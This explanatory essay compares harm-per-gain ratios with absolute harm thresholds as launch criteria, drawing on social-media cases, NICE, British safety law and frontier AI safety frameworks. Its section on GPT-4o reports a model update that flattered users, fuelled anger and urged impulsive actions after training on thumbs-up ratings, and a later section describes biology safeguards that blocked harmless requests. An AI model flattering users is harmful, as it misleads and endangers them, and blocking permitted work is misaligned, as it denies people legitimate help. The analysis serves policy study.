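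Making a safety feature optional is an easy way to satisfy a guardrail on engagement. Only 2 in every 1,000 teenagers adopted Instagram's Take a Break feature, so it could not have reduced excessive use among the other 998. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that the feature "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". Stanciuc (2026), in *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less than hoped*, reports that internal documents put use among teenagers at 1.8%, a higher figure that may count anyone who had ever turned it on. Meta's public announcement instead emphasized that more than 90% of people who turned the feature on kept it on. Meta made it the default for teen accounts in late 2024.

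The trial ended in a proposed settlement with 47 states, in which Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and introduce a "hard cap" on children's daily time on Facebook and Instagram (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta will also stop sending children push notifications during weekday school hours. Unlike Meta's internal guardrails, the time cap limits the proxy itself, so a child's use cannot exceed it no matter how much the extra minutes would be worth to the company.

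Measuring the trade-off can itself cause harm. In 2021, TikTok changed its algorithm to stop flooding people with harmful content, but kept the old version for 10% of US users, about 15 million people, for up to a year to find out whether the safer feed was less "sticky". According to a sealed company document, first reported by Bloomberg and described in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), this group included a 16-year-old who was shown suicide and self-harm content and later died by suicide. TikTok says it is committed to user safety.

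A long comparison can detect effects that a two-week test would miss, but it doesn't need 15 million people. If TikTok use varied as much relative to its average as Facebook use did in the toxicity-hiding experiment, a group of 1.5 million would give an estimate of average daily use with a standard error of about 0.2%, even from a single day's data. Using a smaller group would have exposed far fewer people to the older feed.

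### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI made the mistake of approving an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, without measuring the relevant harm. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

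The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the few users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Training had already rewarded the model for good ratings, so good ratings in the test were weak evidence that its answers were better. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harms by malicious users. OpenAI also tested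 for hallucination and deception, but used those results mainly to track progress.

OpenAI decided to trust the positive signals from users, which it later called "the wrong call". It released the update on April 24 and 25, changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 to reduce the problem, and began a full rollback the next day. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

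Neither account gives the gain in user ratings or the increase in sycophancy, so outsiders cannot calculate a harm-per-gain ratio. OpenAI could not have used such a ratio in its own decision either, because it measured the gain but not the sycophancy.

Afterward, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgment. This rule limits harm, whereas Meta's guardrails limited losses of revenue and engagement. But OpenAI did not say how much sycophancy would block a launch, so its reviewers still have to decide case by case.

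## Harm-per-gain ratios and absolute thresholds as deployment criteria

A company that measures both the gain and the harm of a launch can set a limit on harm in two ways. Under a *ratio cap*, it approves the launch if the harm divided by the gain is no more than a chosen number. Under an absolute threshold, or *harm cap*, it approves the launch if the harm is no more than a chosen number, whatever the gain.

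The two rules can lead to opposite decisions. In this invented example, gain is measured in thousands of extra hours of use per week and harm in thousands of extra hostile posts seen per week, both relative to the current product.

| Launch | Gain | Harm | Harm per unit of gain | Ratio cap of 0.22 | Harm cap of 15 | Both caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
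| B | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Launch B does 40 times as much harm as C, but B passes the ratio cap and C fails it. Under the harm cap, C passes and B fails, even though C does the most harm per unit of gain of the three launches. A company that requires launches to pass both caps rejects B and C, giving up 102,000 hours of use to avoid 20,500 hostile posts.

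Neither rule limits total harm if the company applies it to one launch at a time. Sixteen launches like A would each pass both tests, but together they would add 16,000 hostile posts and exceed the harm cap, even though their combined ratio would still be 0.10. A cap on each launch also gives teams an incentive to split their work. If B consists of two halves that each add 50 units of gain and 10 of harm, both halves pass.

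Applying the harm cap to the running total since a fixed baseline closes both loopholes. Fifteen launches like A can then go ahead, and the sixteenth has to wait until someone removes harm elsewhere. The cap now works as a budget, and the ratio helps decide how to allocate it, because launches with low ratios bring the most gain per unit of harm. Choosing the lowest ratios first works well when each launch is small compared with the budget, but it can choose badly when launches are larger. With a budget of 20.5, a company using this method would choose A, have no room for B, and finish with A and C for a gain of 12, although B and C would have fit exactly and brought a gain of 102.

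### The case for a ratio cap

The amount of harm alone doesn't show whether a launch is worthwhile. Large services produce more benefit and more harm, so a fixed cap of 15 could block a minor improvement to an app with a billion users while permitting a nearly useless and fairly harmful feature on a small one. A ratio lets the company compare the two launches and avoid giving up a large benefit to prevent a small harm. If 0.22 hostile posts per hour is the most that people would accept, B has a net benefit equivalent to 2,000 fewer hostile posts a week, while C has a small net loss, equivalent to 60 more.

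Medicine has used a rule of this kind for decades. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's National Health Service on which treatments to fund, applies a limit to the cost-effectiveness ratio described earlier. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY equals one year in full health. The cost counts as a harm because the money would otherwise have treated other patients. For about two decades, NICE generally approved treatments costing less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, which let it judge hip replacements and cancer drugs on the same scale.

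A good ratio does not limit the total. A cheap and effective drug that millions of people need can pass NICE's test and still use up money that hospitals have already committed. In 2017, NICE and the health service added a budget impact test. Any drug expected to cost more than £20 million in one of its first three years led to negotiations with the manufacturer, even if its ratio was acceptable. This test reasonably answers the objection about scale, but it does so by adding a second rule, which the ratio needs.

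A harm-per-gain ratio also means little if the gain it measures isn't a benefit. In El and Zou's simulated market, one seller's extra sales were the others' losses, so a ratio cap would have accepted some misleading pitches for no overall gain in sales. A better metric would solve this in principle. NICE counts health rather than doses sold, and a platform could count posts that people say they want more of. But companies have far better data on clicks and minutes than on whether users valued them.

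Gains and harms often fall on different people. In Kalra's experiment in India, many toxic posts attacked a Muslim minority, while the extra viewing came from users who apparently liked such posts. The problem is easier for NICE because any patient might one day need either the new drug or the treatment it displaces. NICE still multiplies health gains for people with severe illnesses by 1.2 or 1.7. A platform could likewise give more weight to harm to a targeted group, or set a separate cap for that group. Weights would make it visible that some people gain at others' expense, but wouldn't give the people harmed any say in it.

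Drifting baselines cause a subtler problem. If every launch has a ratio below 0.22 and the measured gains and harms last, the combined ratio is also below 0.22. But the gains and harms may not last. Facebook's users were more active after a month with fewer quality measures in their feeds, but less active after two years. If launch A kept all its harm and lost 60% of its gain, its ratio would rise from 0.10 to 0.25, above the limit. The company can detect such changes by keeping a small group of users on the original product, provided that product is safe enough for them.

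Finally, someone has to choose the acceptable rate, so a ratio cap is as open to political pressure as any other limit. The health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the health service was producing a quality-adjusted life year for about £13,000 of spending. If so, spending £30,000 to gain one such year deprived other patients of about 2.3. Yet in December 2025 the British government agreed to raise NICE's threshold range to £25,000–£35,000 as part of a deal with the United States over medicine prices.

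### The case for an absolute threshold

With a cap on total harm, people know the worst they can expect, but a cap on harm per unit of gain lets the permitted harm grow with the company's success, which outsiders can neither predict nor control.

Thresholds also have an advantage when harm gets rapidly worse as it accumulates. A cap on the marginal harm-per-gain ratio works like a price on harm. When the rule-maker knows everything, a price on harm and a limit on it can lead to the same choice, as with the training algorithms described earlier. In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman showed how to choose between them when the rule-maker doesn't know how much gain is at stake.

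Suppose the first unit of harm brings a developer a gain worth either 8 or 12, with equal probability, and each further unit brings 1 less than the one before. Only the developer knows which case applies. The rule-maker can cap harm at 2 units or charge 8 per unit.

| | Low-gain case | High-gain case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm under a cap of 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Harm under a charge of 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Best level if damage per unit rises steeply (4 times the level of harm) | 1.6 | 2.4 |
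| Best level if damage per unit is nearly constant (7.5 plus a quarter of the level) | 0.4 | 3.6 |

When damage rises steeply, the cap misses the best level by 0.4 units and the charge misses it by 1.6. When damage per unit is nearly constant, the errors are reversed. A ratio cap therefore suits harms such as mildly annoying posts, where the thousandth post is about as bad as the first. A harm cap suits harms with a tipping point, such as abuse that drives a whole group off a platform.

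Irreversible harm strengthens the case for absolute thresholds. A launch with a 1% chance of permanent disaster may have a low expected harm-per-gain ratio if its gain is large. After 100 such launches with independent risks, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%, and that disaster may end the gains from every earlier launch. Preventing this accumulation of risk requires a limit on the cumulative probability of disaster across launches.

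Absolute thresholds are also easier to enforce than ratio caps. To prove that a company broke a ratio cap, an outsider needs to know both the harm and the gain, and companies rarely publish the gain. An absolute threshold requires only the harm measurement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) adds that an explicit limit gives people a reference point for seeing when a company weakens its standards.

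A harm cap has drawbacks. If the cap is 15, a company at 14 units of harm has no reason to get down to 5. The cap also ignores benefit, so B fails for being 5 units over, no matter how much good it does. The cap's exact value is also partly arbitrary, since nothing changes abruptly between 14.9 and 15.1.

The most practical difficulty is measurement. Suppose a launch has a measured harm of 14 with a standard error of 2. If the cap works like a guardrail test, the company has to show with 95% confidence that harm is below 15. The launch fails, because the measured harm would have to be about 11.7 or lower. This margin protects the public but blocks some launches whose true harm is below the cap. It also encourages the company to measure better, because halving the standard error would raise the highest acceptable measurement to 13.4.

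### British safety law combines the two

British regulators answer several of these objections by using a threshold and a ratio together. The Health and Safety Executive set out the approach in its 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The limit for most workers is a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000, and the limit for members of the public exposed to someone else's hazard is 1 in 10,000. Risks above these limits are intolerable, and a business must reduce them or stop, whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. Regulators usually require no further action when the risk is below about 1 in a million.

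Between those levels, the business must keep reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when a mine roadway collapsed. The court held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This ratio test is deliberately biased toward safety, since a precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth is still compulsory.

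If 100 workers each face a 1 in 2,000 risk of death per year, a guard rail that halves that risk for 20 years would prevent half a death on average. The Executive valued preventing a death at £1 million in 2001, so the rail's benefit would be £500,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would require the employer to spend up to that amount. The Executive has no official figure for gross disproportion, but its guidance mentions a factor of up to 3 for workers. With a factor of 3, the employer would have to spend up to £1.5 million.

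The same test would require a change to launch A in the earlier example. Suppose that a filter could halve its harm, from 1 to 0.5, but would cut its gain from 10 to 6. At 0.22 units of harm per unit of gain, the harm removed is equivalent to about 2.3 units of gain, so a plain ratio test would not require a filter that reduces gain by 4. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company would have to accept a loss of up to 6.8 units, so it would have to use the filter. The harm cap alone would not require the filter, because A's harm was already far below the cap.

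This combination is better than either rule alone, but it doesn't limit the number of people exposed to the risk. If a million workers each faced a 1-in-1,000 risk of death per year, about 1,000 would die each year. The Executive therefore has a separate criterion for large accidents. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years.

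### Capability thresholds for AI models

Developers of the most capable AI models apply absolute thresholds mainly to catastrophes, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. They can't count such attacks in a one-week test, so they set thresholds on what a model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. Developers can still release a model that crosses a threshold if they add those safeguards.

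None of these thresholds is as exact as the British accident criterion. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria and found that no company stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI used more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Neither company gave an acceptable probability. No framework set a measurable minimum for safeguards either, such as the highest acceptable success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions.

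Regulators mostly let companies set their own thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires written acceptance criteria for each systemic risk. Companies normally express these as measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and must allow a safety margin. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company also faces less risk of penalties under such a law if it commits to little in its framework.

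#### Anthropic's biology threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

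In November it reached the same conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams used the model on difficult research tasks, including one on viruses that infect bacteria, and graders rated their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In the virus task, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within the 16-hour limit without the model.

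Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what result would have led to a different one. The question matters because a threshold without a stated test loses much of the clarity that justifies having one. The estimated time saved rose by nearly 80% between the two models, and outsiders can't tell whether another 80% would cross the threshold. Mowshowitz also warns that this kind of test might miss a sudden jump in capability.

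Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a number but is no easier to measure. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets it at either AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly results from automated research. According to Mowshowitz, METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He thinks Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed.

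The estimate and the threshold may measure slightly different things, since the policy warns that doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress. Still, a range from just below 2 to 3 doesn't show whether a company is above or below 2. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't resolve the question themselves.

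#### What the safeguards cost

A capability threshold can block useful work along with dangerous work. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent queries on some topics to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and were triggered in under 5% of sessions. Two months later, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce these false alarms, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

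That correction counts against critics who think thresholds must ignore benefits. The company kept its threshold but reduced the benefits lost by enforcing it. It also offers the same model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This is like releasing launch B from the earlier example only to the users least likely to cause its harm, which works only if the company can identify those users.

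### Marginal risk and other companies' models

Some developers compare a model's risk with the risk from other companies' models, an approach called *marginal risk*. Stelling and colleagues found such clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks. Anthropic's framework allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Meta's framework applied its strictest rule only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. These rules still limit harm, but the limits depend partly on other companies' models.

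There is a serious argument for deployment criteria that take other developers' behavior into account. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the world may lose the careful developer's safety research and face the same danger anyway. Anthropic gives this reason for the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in February 2026. The earlier policy committed the company to keep its models' absolute risk acceptable, whatever others did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes no unconditional promise to meet the industry-wide standard.

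Marginal reasoning can also leave much of a large harm uncounted when several companies contribute to it. Suppose a group of attackers has a 2% chance of success without AI, 10% with either of two companies' models, and 11% with both. Each company can correctly claim that withdrawing its model would lower the chance by only one percentage point. Together, the two models raise it by nine points, so seven points are counted by neither company. Stelling and colleagues raise the related worry that companies which measure risk against each other could weaken their standards together.

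Absolute thresholds and marginal-risk clauses both give companies a reason to distort the facts. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that a company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold if doing so would require costly safeguards. A company with a marginal-risk clause has an incentive to argue that its contribution is small. Williams and Freund think it is better to drop a promise openly than to keep one that nobody will follow. But they also expect that Anthropic will be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risk now that it has dropped its commitment to pause.

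A fixed baseline reduces the problem because competitors' later releases can't weaken the comparison. Under Anthropic's policy, the test for new biological weapons is whether a well-funded team could do with the model what would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist. The policy's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic can still change the threshold itself. The contents of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons as updated since the previous report.

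### A limit on capability itself

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that developers limit the proxy directly. It argues that there are reasons both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

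OpenAI suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. The proposal does tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, so Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, is too harsh in calling it a way of saying "there are no limits". But nobody can violate the limit until developers agree on a number and a test of monitoring.

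Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures a week before Anthropic replied on December 4. In that reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers the measure an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic pointed out that a limit would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the time a limit makes them wait to find better ways to train models.

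Lorica highlights a comparison that shows how much reinforcement learning can add to capability. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss on text prediction, from which perplexity is calculated. Their capability scores were 127 and 149 respectively, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would not have distinguished between them. It would also become a target for optimization, because developers would have a strong incentive to look for capability that perplexity doesn't measure. Limiting several measures at once would make this harder, and Pachocki's version allows for measurements other than loss.

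### What the choice depends on

Much of the disagreement is about whether harms can be added up. A ratio requires one number for harm, so someone must decide how many insults equal a threat. People who think no number of extra viewing hours could justify a teenager's suicide won't accept any exchange rate between the two, so for them the only coherent rule is a separate limit on severe harm. A cap of 15,000 hostile posts avoids weighing harm against benefit, but it still adds harms together by counting each post as equally bad. A company can respect both views by using a ratio for mild, common harms and a separate limit for each severe one.

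Whether harm can be undone matters just as much. OpenAI began rolling back its flattering model within days, so it could reasonably have launched under a ratio rule and corrected its mistakes afterward. On X, switching off the algorithm did not reverse the political shift that had followed from switching it on. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies. For launches like these, the limit has to apply before launch and allow for measurement error.

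The hardest question is who has the right to make the trade. When NICE accepts a cost, it acts for a public that both pays for the health service and uses it. Meta set its own cap on the revenue it would lose to remove scam ads. It kept the revenue, and the victims had no part in the decision. A harm cap protects people in the victims' position better than a ratio does, because the company can't outweigh their losses with its own gains. But the cap adds little protection if the company also chooses it and judges whether it has been crossed. According to Williams and Freund, if Anthropic's decision to proceed relies partly on a marginal-risk argument, the risk report must be approved by its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in its governance. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of these reports only in narrow circumstances.
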